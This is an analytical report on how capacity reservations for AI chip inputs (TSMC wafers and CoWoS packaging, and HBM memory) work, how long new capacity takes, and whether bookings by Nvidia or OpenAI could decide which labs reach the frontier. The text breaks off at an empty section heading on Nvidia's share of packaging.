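# Capacity reservation in chip supply chains and its effect on which AI labs can reach the frontier

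## Which steps in making an AI chip run short, and how long does new capacity take?

AI developers train and run their models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic those models need. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, but Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium do the same job. A developer's compute is the chip time available to it. Frontier labs, whose best models are at or near the strongest in the world, need enormous amounts of compute.

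Accelerators come from a handful of factories that cannot grow quickly, so buyers book output years ahead. A capacity reservation is an agreement that gives a buyer a claim on a factory's future output. Reservations help a manufacturer decide what to build, but a buyer that books enough could leave rivals short of chips and so determine which labs reach the frontier. How serious this risk is depends first on how quickly manufacturers can add output. A booking gives its holder little power over rivals if a manufacturer can double its output within months, but that power may outlast several generations of AI models if new output takes four years.

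### One accelerator, from order to data centre

The chain begins with chip designers, which design accelerators and pay other companies to make them. Nvidia and AMD sell theirs to outside customers. Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon's Annapurna Labs develops Trainium with support from firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to the research group Epoch AI.

The designer sends its finished design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Lithography machines there print the circuits onto a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, which yields a few dozen usable accelerator dies (bare chips). Accelerators need leading-edge nodes, the newest manufacturing processes. Node names such as N5 and N3, for the 5- and 3-nanometre families, label generations and no longer correspond to a measurement on the chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, has about 90%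 of the world's leading-edge capacity, and its only competitors are Samsung and Intel. All three buy their most advanced lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

Meanwhile SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. Advanced packaging then connects the memory to the logic die. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they lie side by side on a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them, because conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough. Server makers such as Foxconn mount the packaged chips in racks with processors and networking gear. A cloud company installs the racks in a data centre and rents the compute to a lab, unless the lab belongs to the same company, as at Google.

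Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored these steps on the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all firms' market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174, while cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of frontier models about 1,150. The packaging score is 90 squared, so it depends entirely on one estimate of TSMC's share. A high score also does not mean that a step runs short, because even a single supplier can build enough capacity.

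Akimitsu also argues that higher input prices matter less than shortages, because an upstream input is only a small part of the final product's cost. This is truer of packaging than of memory. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, HBM made up 63% of spending on accelerator components and packaging 15%. TSMC is reportedly considering a 20% increase in the price of its CoWoS packaging (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). That would add about 3% to total component costs, while a 20% increase in the price of HBM would add nearly 13%.

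### What four chip designers used in 2025

Epoch AI estimated that accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply (by value) in 2025, but only about 12% of its leading-edge logic wafers.

Nobody publishes these numbers, so Epoch AI worked them out from both ends. For the supply of logic wafers it divided TSMC's revenue at each node by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled up for the other foundries, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. It took the size of the HBM market from Micron's public statements ($18 billion in 2024, $35 billion in 2025). For CoWoS it drew a straight line between analysts' year-end capacity figures and added up the months. On the demand side it inferred the number of chips from company revenue, added the stock that Nvidia and AMD were holding, and converted chips into inputs. For packaging, the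 conversion is:

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)

The logic formula has the same form, with an extra factor for dies that fail before packaging. Each uncertain input was a range, and the reported result is the median of many simulation runs using values drawn from those ranges.

A chip sold in December used up its inputs months earlier. Epoch AI estimated that logic is fabricated about 16 weeks before shipment and packaged about 8 weeks before, by which time the memory has also been bought. It therefore compared 2025's chips with wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. A later Epoch AI dataset uses a shorter logic lag of 10 weeks, counted from the finished wafer. Its shares are slightly different, at about 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of leading-edge logic, but the overall picture is the same.

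These shares alone don't show where the bottleneck is, because manufacturers make HBM and CoWoS packages almost exclusively for AI chips, and accelerator designers would take most of both even in a glut. The quarterly figures are better evidence. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next (a figure the dataset's makers call fragile), then between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM rose from 64–68% through 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025. Part of that rise came from the loss of Chinese buyers, who had stockpiled HBM until US export controls took effect in December 2024. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month.

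Phones, PCs and networking chips kept logic lines busy even though AI accelerators took a share of 10 or 12%. Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four accelerator designers combined. An accelerator designer that wanted more logic wafers in 2025 could outbid a phone company for them, but to get more HBM or CoWoS it generally had to wait for suppliers to build more capacity.

Epoch AI's estimates leave out the chips and memory that suppliers held in stock for Google and Amazon, which probably makes those two companies look smaller than they are. Epoch AI puts Google's packaging in 2025 at 81,000 wafers, while JP Morgan puts Broadcom's at 96,000, a figure that may include other customers' chips. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI's totals are close to outside estimates. Errors of this size would not close a gap between 10% and 90%.

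### From packaging to wafers and memory, and back again

Packaging was the first step to run short after ChatGPT's release set off the AI boom. At the end of 2023 TSMC could process perhaps 15,000 CoWoS wafers a month, and the shortage lasted into early 2025. Memory ran short next. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that the HBM shortage will last through 2027 and reports that customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including lithography machines.

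By March 2026, leading-edge wafers were the scarcest input. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes the change to several companies moving to the N3 process at around the same time. Nvidia's Blackwell generation uses a process in the N5 family, but its successor, Rubin, uses N3. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's newest chips have also moved to N3, as have many of the processors and network switches used alongside them. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares are not comparable with Epoch AI's 10%, which covers N5 as well as N3 and counts only accelerators. At 86%, AI buyers would have hardly anyone to outbid except each other, so the easy remedy of 2025 would no longer be available.

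Chipmaking machines have to stand in a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air and tight dust control, and TSMC has no finished cleanroom space left. It cannot install more machines to make N3 wafers until new buildings are ready, but it can get more wafers out of its existing lines. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 to run above 100% of its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, with some process steps moved to other fabs (chip factories).

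TSMC's past caution explains part of the shortfall. The AI build-out began in late 2022, yet TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, explained that the company used to stop adding capacity to a node once the node reached its target, but no longer does so for N3. Wei also does not take orders at face value. He said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that every customer tells him the truth about its own demand, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC staff check the progress of customers' data centres so that its chips do not end up in a warehouse. This caution is sensible for a company that will spend $60–64 billion in 2026, but it also means that supply falls short of demand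 when customers' forecasts are right.

Memory makers are also short of cleanroom space. A bit of HBM uses about three times as much wafer as a bit of ordinary memory, and the ratio is rising towards four with HBM4. Every extra HBM wafer therefore takes a good deal of memory away from phones and computers. As ordinary memory grew scarce, its price soared, and its margins rose close to or above those on HBM. Memory makers have therefore lost their incentive to shift wafers to HBM, at least for 2026, and accelerator designers who want more HBM will probably have to pay above their current contract prices.

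In the same March article, Chiam and colleagues described TSMC's CoWoS packaging as tight but easing. Four months later Wei told analysts that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." Wang (2026) reported the same for the trade paper DIGITIMES in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. The March and July accounts may both have been right when they appeared. SemiAnalysis noted that TSMC sized its packaging plans to the N3 wafers it expected to have, so any extra wafers would shift the shortage to packaging. By mid-September, Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found N3, its successor N2 and CoWoS all in short supply. It seems better to think of three scarce inputs, with the worst shortage moving among them, than of one bottleneck that TSMC clears before the next appears.

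### TSMC's packaging capacity, 2023 to 2028

TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so every figure in the table below is an outside estimate or a supplier report. The figures up to 2025 come from analysts, via Epoch AI. Figures for later years come mainly from TSMC's equipment suppliers, as reported in July 2026 in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) and, with more numbers, in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives a figure for 2028.

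| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Analysts' estimate (Epoch AI) |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Analysts' estimate (Epoch AI) |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Analysts' estimate (Epoch AI) |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Earlier forecast (Epoch AI) |
| 2026 | over 130,000 | Suppliers' figure, July 2026 (东方财富网) |
| 2027 | at least 200,000; 240,000–260,000 if all goes well | Suppliers' reports (Chen; 东方财富网) |
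| 2028 | 260,000 | Reported plan (AsiaAI.FYI) |

TSMC's packaging capacity grew by a factor of about two and a half in 2024 and nearly doubled in 2025, and if the supplier reports are right, it has nearly doubled again in 2026. The estimate for the end of 2026 rose from 110,000 to over 130,000 during the year, which suggests that TSMC can add packaging capacity at fairly short notice. Forecasts disagree about whether capacity will reach 260,000 during 2027 or a year later.

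The number of finished accelerators grows more slowly than packaging capacity measured in wafers a month, though, because packages keep getting larger. The largest now in production cover five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and TSMC is developing versions that cover nine and fourteen times that area. Larger packages carry more computing power, but fewer fit on each packaging wafer.

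### Ways round TSMC

Packaging is the easiest step to move to another supplier. TSMC outsources some packaging to firms such as ASE and Amkor, and Focus Taiwan reported that Wei said in April it would continue to do so. Nvidia went to Amkor to package H200 accelerators for China when export licences began to look possible. By September, according to AsiaAI.FYI, Nvidia and the big cloud companies were seeking capacity from Amkor and UMC, a smaller Taiwanese foundry.

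Intel offers an alternative called EMIB. It sets small silicon bridges into the base of the package only where two dies need to exchange data, instead of laying all the dies on one large slab of silicon. Google and Amazon are adopting it to differing degrees for TPUs and Trainium. Wei welcomes the competition because if Intel packages more chips, TSMC can sell more wafers, which bring in most of its revenue. But using Intel or Amkor relieves only the packaging shortage, since the chips usually still need TSMC's logic wafers and always need HBM from one of three firms.

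Replacing TSMC's wafers is much harder. Samsung's foundry has won Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, though Tesla is also having TSMC make them, and it has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Intel has the backing of the US government. But a customer that moves a design to either foundry has to learn the new process, run test chips and then wait for capacity, which Wei estimates takes about five years. Wei runs TSMC and has an interest in saying so, but a leading-edge design does depend on the details of one foundry's process, and Samsung and Intel have taken few of TSMC's customers despite years of trying. Elon Musk's planned Terafab would add another maker. In October Wei said that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity if TSMC ran the plant, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript and report of that month's earnings call.

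The quickest source of extra N3 wafers is the phone industry. Expensive memory raises the price of phones, people buy fewer of them, and phone companies give up wafers that TSMC can sell to accelerator designers. Chiam and colleagues calculated that if 5% of the 437,000 N3 wafers due to go into phone chips in 2026 went to AI instead, they would make about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more v7 TPUs. Moving 25% would make about 700,000 or 1.5 million, provided there was enough memory and packaging for them. TSMC's phone revenue fell 11% in the first quarter of 2026 and 4% in the second, then rose 10% in the third. Phone revenue is only a rough guide, since it covers every node and varies with the autumn launch of new iPhones, but it doesn't suggest that phone companies have released many wafers.

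### How long new capacity takes

Switching existing wafer capacity from phone chips to accelerators takes the least time. If the accelerator's design is already in production, a wafer becomes a finished chip in about four months, according to Epoch AI. TSMC also converts N5 machines to make N3 wafers and shares work among its N7, N5 and N3 lines. These gains are limited because none of these steps adds a building.

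A packaging line takes slightly longer. Equipment makers quote at least seven to nine months between order and delivery, and in July some feared missing their delivery dates because TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its 2027 orders. With installation and testing, a fair guess for adding capacity at an existing site is a year or somewhat more, which is consistent with the doublings in the table.

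A leading-edge fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up to full output, according to Wei. TSMC's new N3 fabs are due to start volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and in Japan in 2028. In October TSMC added another in Tainan, due in the first half of 2028, about a year and a half after the announcement. That is faster than Wei's estimate, perhaps because the fab joins an existing cluster, but volume production is only the start of the ramp. Any newcomer faces a wait of five to seven years to develop a new node from scratch and fill fabs with it.

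The lead time for new memory capacity is harder to estimate. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can convert ordinary memory lines faster than they can build new ones, but this worsens the shortage for buyers of ordinary memory.

A packaging reservation gives its holder perhaps a year's lead before new lines can serve a rival, while an N3 wafer reservation can matter into 2028. According to a TSMC statement reposted by SemiWiki, customers now engage with the foundry at least two to three years in advance, about as long as a fab takes to build. A chip designer that approaches TSMC late, even with money and a finished N3 design, must get wafers from a customer that already has them or wait for the next fab.

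## What is a capacity reservation, and how firm is it?

A buyer that approaches TSMC or SK Hynix early may get anything from an informal assurance to a legally enforceable contract, and headlines tend to call all of these deals. The terms affect whether other buyers can still get the capacity. A rival may be able to buy it if the holder can withdraw without penalty and does so, or outbid the holder if the supplier can withdraw without penalty.

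### Six forms of booking

The table lists the forms from weakest to firmest, based mainly on what the buyer loses if it changes its mind. Companies publish few of these contracts and often combine two or three forms in one, so the entries describe typical terms.

| Form | What the buyer pays | What the supplier owes | On default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier goodwill | Nothing beyond its ordinary orders | Nothing enforceable, though it may favour the buyer in a shortage | Neither side can sue, but the relationship suffers |
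| Letter of intent | Nothing | At most, to negotiate | Usually no claim for either side |
| Long-term agreement | The price of what it takes, often under a set formula | Agreed volumes over several years | Usually renegotiation, or damages if the terms are specific enough |
| Option with a reservation fee | A fee for each unit reserved, then a price for each unit used | Reserved capacity, ready on the agreed date | The buyer loses the fee; a supplier that fails must refund it and may owe damages |
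| Prepayment | Part or all of the price before delivery | Goods to the value of the money | The buyer risks its deposit; a supplier that fails must refund it |
| Take-or-pay | The full price of the agreed quantity, used or not | The agreed quantity on the agreed terms | The buyer still owes the money, except for goods the supplier failed to offer |

Goodwill can matter a lot in a shortage. Carmakers use a system called turn-and-earn, in which a dealer's share of a scarce model depends on how many cars it has sold before. Dealers can therefore influence their future share through what they sell now (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999, *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*). A chip supplier that allocates capacity by past purchases will favour an established chip designer over a newcomer with the same need and the same money.

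The size of a letter of intent is a poor guide to its firmness. In 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and up to $100 billion of investment. Two months later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that it was still at the letter-of-intent stage, as Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune. In July 2026, the South Korean government announced five-year semiconductor cooperation worth $950 billion between Korean companies and foreign technology firms. More than $500 billion of this is a partnership between SK Group and Nvidia that includes data centres as well as memory. The two companies formalised it with letters of intent (NVIDIA, 2026). Samsung's $200 billion share rests on a memorandum of understanding with Broadcom. The research firm TrendForce, in *South Korea Announces US$950 Billion AI Semiconductor Cooperation* (2026), calls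 the total a cooperation framework and warns against reading it as guaranteed revenue.

Several American cloud companies have signed long-term agreements with memory makers. TrendForce expects that customers without one may pay more and wait longer, but it also thinks the parties could renegotiate volumes, prices and delivery dates if AI spending is lower than expected. These agreements may therefore protect buyers in a shortage better than they protect suppliers in a glut.

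With an option, the buyer pays for that flexibility. *Capacity reservation contracts for high-tech industry* (2007) analyses a version in which the manufacturer deducts the reservation fee from the price if the customer eventually buys, and keeps the fee if not. The customer therefore shares the risk of building too much, which gives the manufacturer a reason to expand further than it would on its own.

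Micron's recent contracts combine prepayment with take-or-pay. In June 2026 the company disclosed 16 "strategic customer agreements", which Fortune (2026) described as binding commitments to buy set volumes from 2026 through 2030. Four of the customers are very large, three are medium-sized and nine are smaller automotive suppliers. The automotive contracts run for only three years, according to Tom's Hardware in *Micron inks long-term supply agreements worth $100 billion*. Prices can move only between a floor and a ceiling, and the ceiling is close to the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Customers put down about $18 billion in cash and $4 billion in letters of credit (a bank's promise to pay), which they forfeit if they walk away.

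According to S&P Global (2026), Micron's managers described the $100 billion as the minimum revenue Micron can enforce under the contracts. They also described the cash deposits as unrestricted, so Micron can spend them before it ships anything. The security covers 22% of the promised revenue. For the rest, Micron depends on its customers staying solvent and, if they refuse to pay, on the courts. The price ceiling on ordinary memory does not protect buyers of HBM, because Micron negotiates HBM prices separately, as TrendForce reported.

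Companies such as Nvidia report the firmest reservations in their accounts as purchase commitments. Even a very firm contract doesn't necessarily stop the supplier from selling to others, but it leaves less to sell them.

### How much a buyer reserves

Suppose that a buyer must reserve capacity before it knows how much it will need. It pays a fee r for each unit that it reserves. Later it learns its demand, pays a further w for each unit it uses and earns v from it. If K is the number of units reserved and D is demand, the buyer uses whichever is smaller, so:

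expected profit = (v − w) × E[min(D, K)] − r × K

where E means the average over all the levels that demand might reach. One more reserved unit costs r for certain. It brings in v − w, but only if demand turns out to be higher than K. The buyer should go on adding units until the expected gain has fallen to the cost:

P(D > K) = r ÷ (v − w)

P(D > K) is the chance that demand exceeds the reservation. With v = 100, w = 40 and r = 15, this is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%, so the buyer reserves up to the 75th percentile of its demand.

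The table below applies the formula to a buyer whose demand follows a bell curve with an average of 1,000 units and a standard deviation of 200. Each later row changes one thing from the first.

| Case | Chance that demand exceeds the reservation | Units reserved |
|---|---|---|
| v = 100, w = 40, r = 15 | 25% | 1,135 |
| Each unit earns more (v = 160) | 12.5% | 1,230 |
| Average forecast rises to 1,300 | 25% | 1,435 |
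| Unreserved units cost 70 on the open market | 50% | 1,000 |
| Take-or-pay at the same total price (r = 55, w = 0) | 55% | 975 |
| No fee (r = 0) | 0% | No limit |

A buyer with a higher margin or a more optimistic forecast reserves more capacity, even if it doesn't consider its rivals. A lab that expects to earn a lot from each unit of compute will therefore book more than a cautious one.

Greater certainty about demand can lower the reservation. If the buyer still expects to need 1,000 units but halves the standard deviation of its forecast, it reserves 1,067 instead of 1,135 because it needs a smaller cushion. Greater certainty raises the reservation only when the fee is more than half the margin, because the buyer then reserves less than its average demand.

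Some reserved capacity will normally go unused. The buyer in the first row has units left over three times out of four, and leaves about 165 of its 1,135 units idle on average. Idle capacity is therefore weak evidence of hoarding. To show that a buyer wanted to keep an input from its rivals, an investigator would need to know the buyer's forecasts and margins and find that it had booked well beyond what they justified.

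The open-market row shows how a shortage reinforces itself, because each company that books early gives the others a reason to do the same. A buyer that can get extra units elsewhere for 70 gains only 30 from each reserved unit it uses, so it books only its average demand. If other companies' bookings empty the open market, the same buyer books 1,135 units, even though its own forecast has not changed.

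The last two rows connect the formula to the forms of contract. Under take-or-pay, the buyer risks the whole price on every unit, so it books fewer units than it would under an option with the same total price. With a letter of intent, it risks nothing and the formula sets no upper limit, so the buyer might as well name the largest demand it can imagine.

The model covers only one period, holds the fee constant however much the buyer books, and assumes that the supplier delivers. In a real shortage, the supplier has to decide whose orders to cut, which the model leaves out.

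### The rationing game

Suppose a factory can make 100 units and divides them in proportion to orders. Two customers each need 80. If both order 80, each gets 50. If the first customer orders 160 instead, it gets 67 and the second gets 33. The second customer can recover its 50 by also ordering 160, and the factory then has orders for 320 units from customers who need 160.

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, called this the rationing game. In their model, several identical retailers order from a manufacturer whose output is uncertain. The paper proves that each retailer orders at least as much as it would if supply were unlimited, and strictly more under mild conditions. Retailers limit how much they exaggerate because, if output is plentiful, they receive everything they ordered and have to pay to store the surplus.

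That brake does not always work. In *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, Cachon and Lariviere (1999) found that proportional allocation may have no stable outcome, meaning no set of orders that every buyer would keep after seeing the others'. In those cases a buyer can justify ordering any amount above its real need.

Such inflated orders have cost suppliers money. In the 1980s there were several perceived shortages of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory from which HBM is made. Computer makers placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. Hewlett-Packard later rationed its LaserJet III printer and could not tell real orders from phantom ones. When it ended the rationing, many resellers cancelled, and the company lost millions of dollars on surplus stock and unnecessary capacity.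 *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), a companion article by the same three researchers, describes both cases.

A supplier can choose an allocation rule that gives customers no reason to exaggerate their orders. Under uniform allocation, it divides capacity equally and gives any capacity a customer doesn't want to the others. If one customer needs 30 units and another needs 90, and the factory makes 100, they get 30 and 70. Cachon and Lariviere found that buyers order exactly what they need under this rule. But an equal split ignores which customers would earn the most from the capacity. In *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999), Cachon and Lariviere showed that no rule that makes buyers tell the truth also maximises their combined profit.

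They also found that a supplier may build more capacity under a rule that customers can game than under one that encourages honest orders. So phantom orders, usually a source of complaint, may sometimes help buyers. If exaggerated forecasts had pushed TSMC and the memory makers to build sooner, labs that are now short of chips would have been better off. But TSMC discounted its customers' forecasts, as Wei's remark about their many truths suggests.

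Lee and colleagues list other remedies. A supplier can allocate by past sales, as General Motors did, tell customers how much capacity it really has, or limit how far they may revise their forecasts. In one common contract, the buyer submits a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% after four weeks and by up to 15% four weeks later, and must then buy that amount. Capacity reservation, also on their list, makes it expensive to exaggerate demand, so Micron's $22 billion of security is better evidence of demand than free forecasts would be.

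Memory makers' order books mix firm contracts with volumes still under negotiation. At the end of October 2026, SK Hynix described its output through 2029 as effectively accounted for, but it was counting both (Jie, 2026, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*). Kim Ki-tae, who runs HBM sales at SK Hynix, said that customers were requesting more than twice the volume it could supply. Real demand surely exceeds supply, since buyers elsewhere are paying large deposits, but it could be well under double. The same demand may also be counted more than once. If a lab discusses a large project with three cloud companies and each of them books accelerators for it, suppliers will count that project three times.

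### OpenAI's letters with Samsung and SK Hynix

On 1 October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed letters of intent in Seoul with Samsung and SK Group, SK Hynix's parent. The letters covered memory for Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. All three companies published the same figure, 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, but described it differently.

OpenAI (2025) presented 900,000 wafer starts a month (the number of blank wafers that enter production) as a target, toward which Samsung and SK Hynix "plan to scale up production". Samsung (2025) described the figure as OpenAI's projected demand, which could reach "up to" that number and which Samsung would help meet. SK Group (2025) said that SK Hynix would set up a production system able to meet OpenAI's demand for HBM up to that level, more than double the industry's HBM capacity at the time. It also said the parties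 would settle supply volumes and arrangements in further discussions. None of the three announcements gave a price, a minimum quantity, a deposit or a delivery date.

The press reported this as a claim on 40% of the world's DRAM. The percentage comes from dividing 900,000 by 2.25 million, the monthly wafer output that the research firm TechInsights expected from the whole industry in 2025. DIGITIMES, in *OpenAI's massive memory deal with Samsung and SK Hynix signals shift*, put Samsung's capacity at 600,000–650,000 wafers a month and SK Hynix's at about 500,000. Meeting the request immediately would have taken about four-fifths of their combined output. An industry source quoted in the same article thought the figure reflected OpenAI's outlook for the next five to ten years. The 40% therefore compares what OpenAI hopes to use in some later year with output in 2025, and world output should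 be larger by then. Some early reports, including TrendForce's *OpenAI's Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output*, did describe the agreements as preliminary, but the percentage was repeated more widely than that caveat.

*Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), written for the investment firm Contrary, used the same number to make a case for deliberate cornering. It treated the letters as contracts for 10.8 million wafers a year and estimated that a 10-gigawatt Stargate would need about 3 million. OpenAI would then be buying more than three times what it needs, perhaps to stop people from running AI models on their own devices. Burch's own figures of three million server boards at half a wafer each come to 1.5 million wafers, not 3 million. Correcting this makes the apparent excess larger, but the argument still fails because OpenAI had not contracted to buy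 the wafers. A buyer that pays no fee has a strong incentive to name a large number, and the reservation formula and the rationing game both predict a gap between that number and the need.

Non-binding letters can still affect the market. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM* argues that these did, because Samsung and SK Hynix together make roughly 78% of the world's DRAM. Other buyers who believed the headline had good reason to order early and in excess, as computer makers did in the 1980s. DRAM prices had risen more than 600% by February 2026, but it is hard to say how much of that rise the letters explain. By Burch's account, Micron had already raised its prices by 30% in September 2025, before the letters, as cloud companies and labs settled their 2026 budgets. The letters therefore can't have started the increase, though they may well have added to it.

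OpenAI's plans have changed since the signing. In March 2026 it and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts. The Deep Dive reported that they had failed to agree on financing and that OpenAI had revised its capacity requirements several times. Some supply has followed the signing, however. OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeño, developed with Broadcom, reportedly uses Samsung's HBM4. TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's head in Korea said OpenAI and Samsung had made significant progress on OpenAI's next generation of chips, but did not specify Samsung's role.

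Altman returned to Seoul at the end of October 2026, just after Samsung announced that its HBM for 2027 was sold out. He met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won. TechRadar reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* that neither company announced a new memory deal. Jie, who also reported on the visit, described the 900,000 wafers as a production target and not a binding order. Some of the volume that SK Hynix counts as under negotiation may be meant for OpenAI, which may also hold firm contracts that it has not disclosed. But a buyer with a secure claim on 40% of the world's DRAM seems very unlikely to still be struggling to get enough memory a year later.

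## Who holds the reservations, and how do frontier labs get a share?

Chip designers hold most of the firm claims on AI chip capacity, and Nvidia's are the largest that any of them has disclosed. OpenAI's widely reported letters to Samsung and SK Hynix are not binding. Frontier labs get their chips from chip designers, either directly or through cloud companies, so a lab's supply depends on how much capacity its suppliers have booked and how they divide it among their customers.

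### Nvidia's purchase commitments

Nvidia reports every quarter how much it has promised to pay suppliers for components and manufacturing capacity. The total rose nearly eightfold in the year to October 2026.

| End of quarter | Supply and capacity commitments | Rise in the quarter | Quarters of sales covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | | 3.3 |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $45 billion | 5.6 |
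| April 2026 | $119 billion | $24 billion | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $160 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $111 billion | 13.4 |

Nvidia reported the totals up to July in its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*, *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* and *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. The October total comes from Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

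The last column divides each total by Nvidia's cost of goods sold in that quarter. In October 2025 the company had ordered enough to keep selling at the same rate for a little over three quarters. A year later it had ordered enough for more than thirteen quarters. The orders won't last that long because sales are growing fast, but Nvidia now buys years ahead instead of months ahead.

Press reports have confused these numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* put the rise at nearly a quarter of a trillion dollars in a single quarter, citing SemiAnalysis. The largest rise that Nvidia has reported is $160 billion. The $530 billion in the headline also combines different kinds of commitments, and only the $279 billion of supply commitments that Nvidia had in July reserves anything in the chip supply chain. The rest was $87 billion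 of cloud contracts, leases, equity investments and capital spending; $56 billion of agreements with AI cloud companies and leases that Nvidia expects to hand on to others; and at most $108.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres.

Nvidia does not publish how much of its $390 billion in supply commitments is for memory. It attributed the $160 billion rise "primarily" to memory, and 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원*, a Korean news-agency report, traced the July total mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Scott (2026), in *Nvidia's $390 Billion Memory Stockpile Deepens Apple's Margin Crisis*, says that memory also made up most of the October rise. If memory was more than half of each rise, it accounts for at least $135 billion, or about a third of the total. If it was nearly all of both rises, its share is about 70%, or higher if the earlier $119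 billion also included memory. Scott's title is wrong to call the $390 billion a memory stockpile, because the total also includes wafers, packaging and other components, and Nvidia hasn't yet received any of it.

Some of the increase comes from higher prices rather than more volume. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027. Nvidia cut its forecast for gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, from 75% to a low of 71–72%. If the price of HBM doubles, a $100 billion contract buys only as many stacks as $50 billion bought before. The number of stacks Nvidia has reserved has therefore grown more slowly than the amounts in the table.

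The commitments fall mostly within the next two or three years. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2028 is roughly calendar 2027. Of the $279 billion outstanding in July 2026, $92 billion was due by January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and only $12 billion in later years. By October, according to Scott, the amount due in fiscal 2028 had risen by about $116 billion to $203 billion, so the new orders were overwhelmingly for 2027. TSMC's next N3 fabs will only be starting volume production that year, and a rival that is short of chips will have few other places to get them.

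By a rough calculation, Nvidia doesn't appear to have booked more supply than it can use. Its revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $410 billion if the last quarter only matches the third. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that management expects growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028, which would bring revenue to about $720 billion. At the gross margin of 72–73% that Kress forecast in August, the goods would cost Nvidia about $200 billion, almost the same as the $203 billion it has committed to pay. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because Nvidia bases its sales forecast on the supply it has secured, but customers' own forecasts pointed to even faster growth.

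Nvidia cannot easily get out of such commitments. When the US government restricted sales of its H20 chip to China in 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, and some investors hoped the company would buy less memory without him. Kress, who became interim chief executive, said supply agreements run through the end of the decade. Judging by the July schedule, very little of the money is due after January 2029, so the later years of those agreements probably leave most volumes or prices open.

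### How much of the packaging is Nvidia's?

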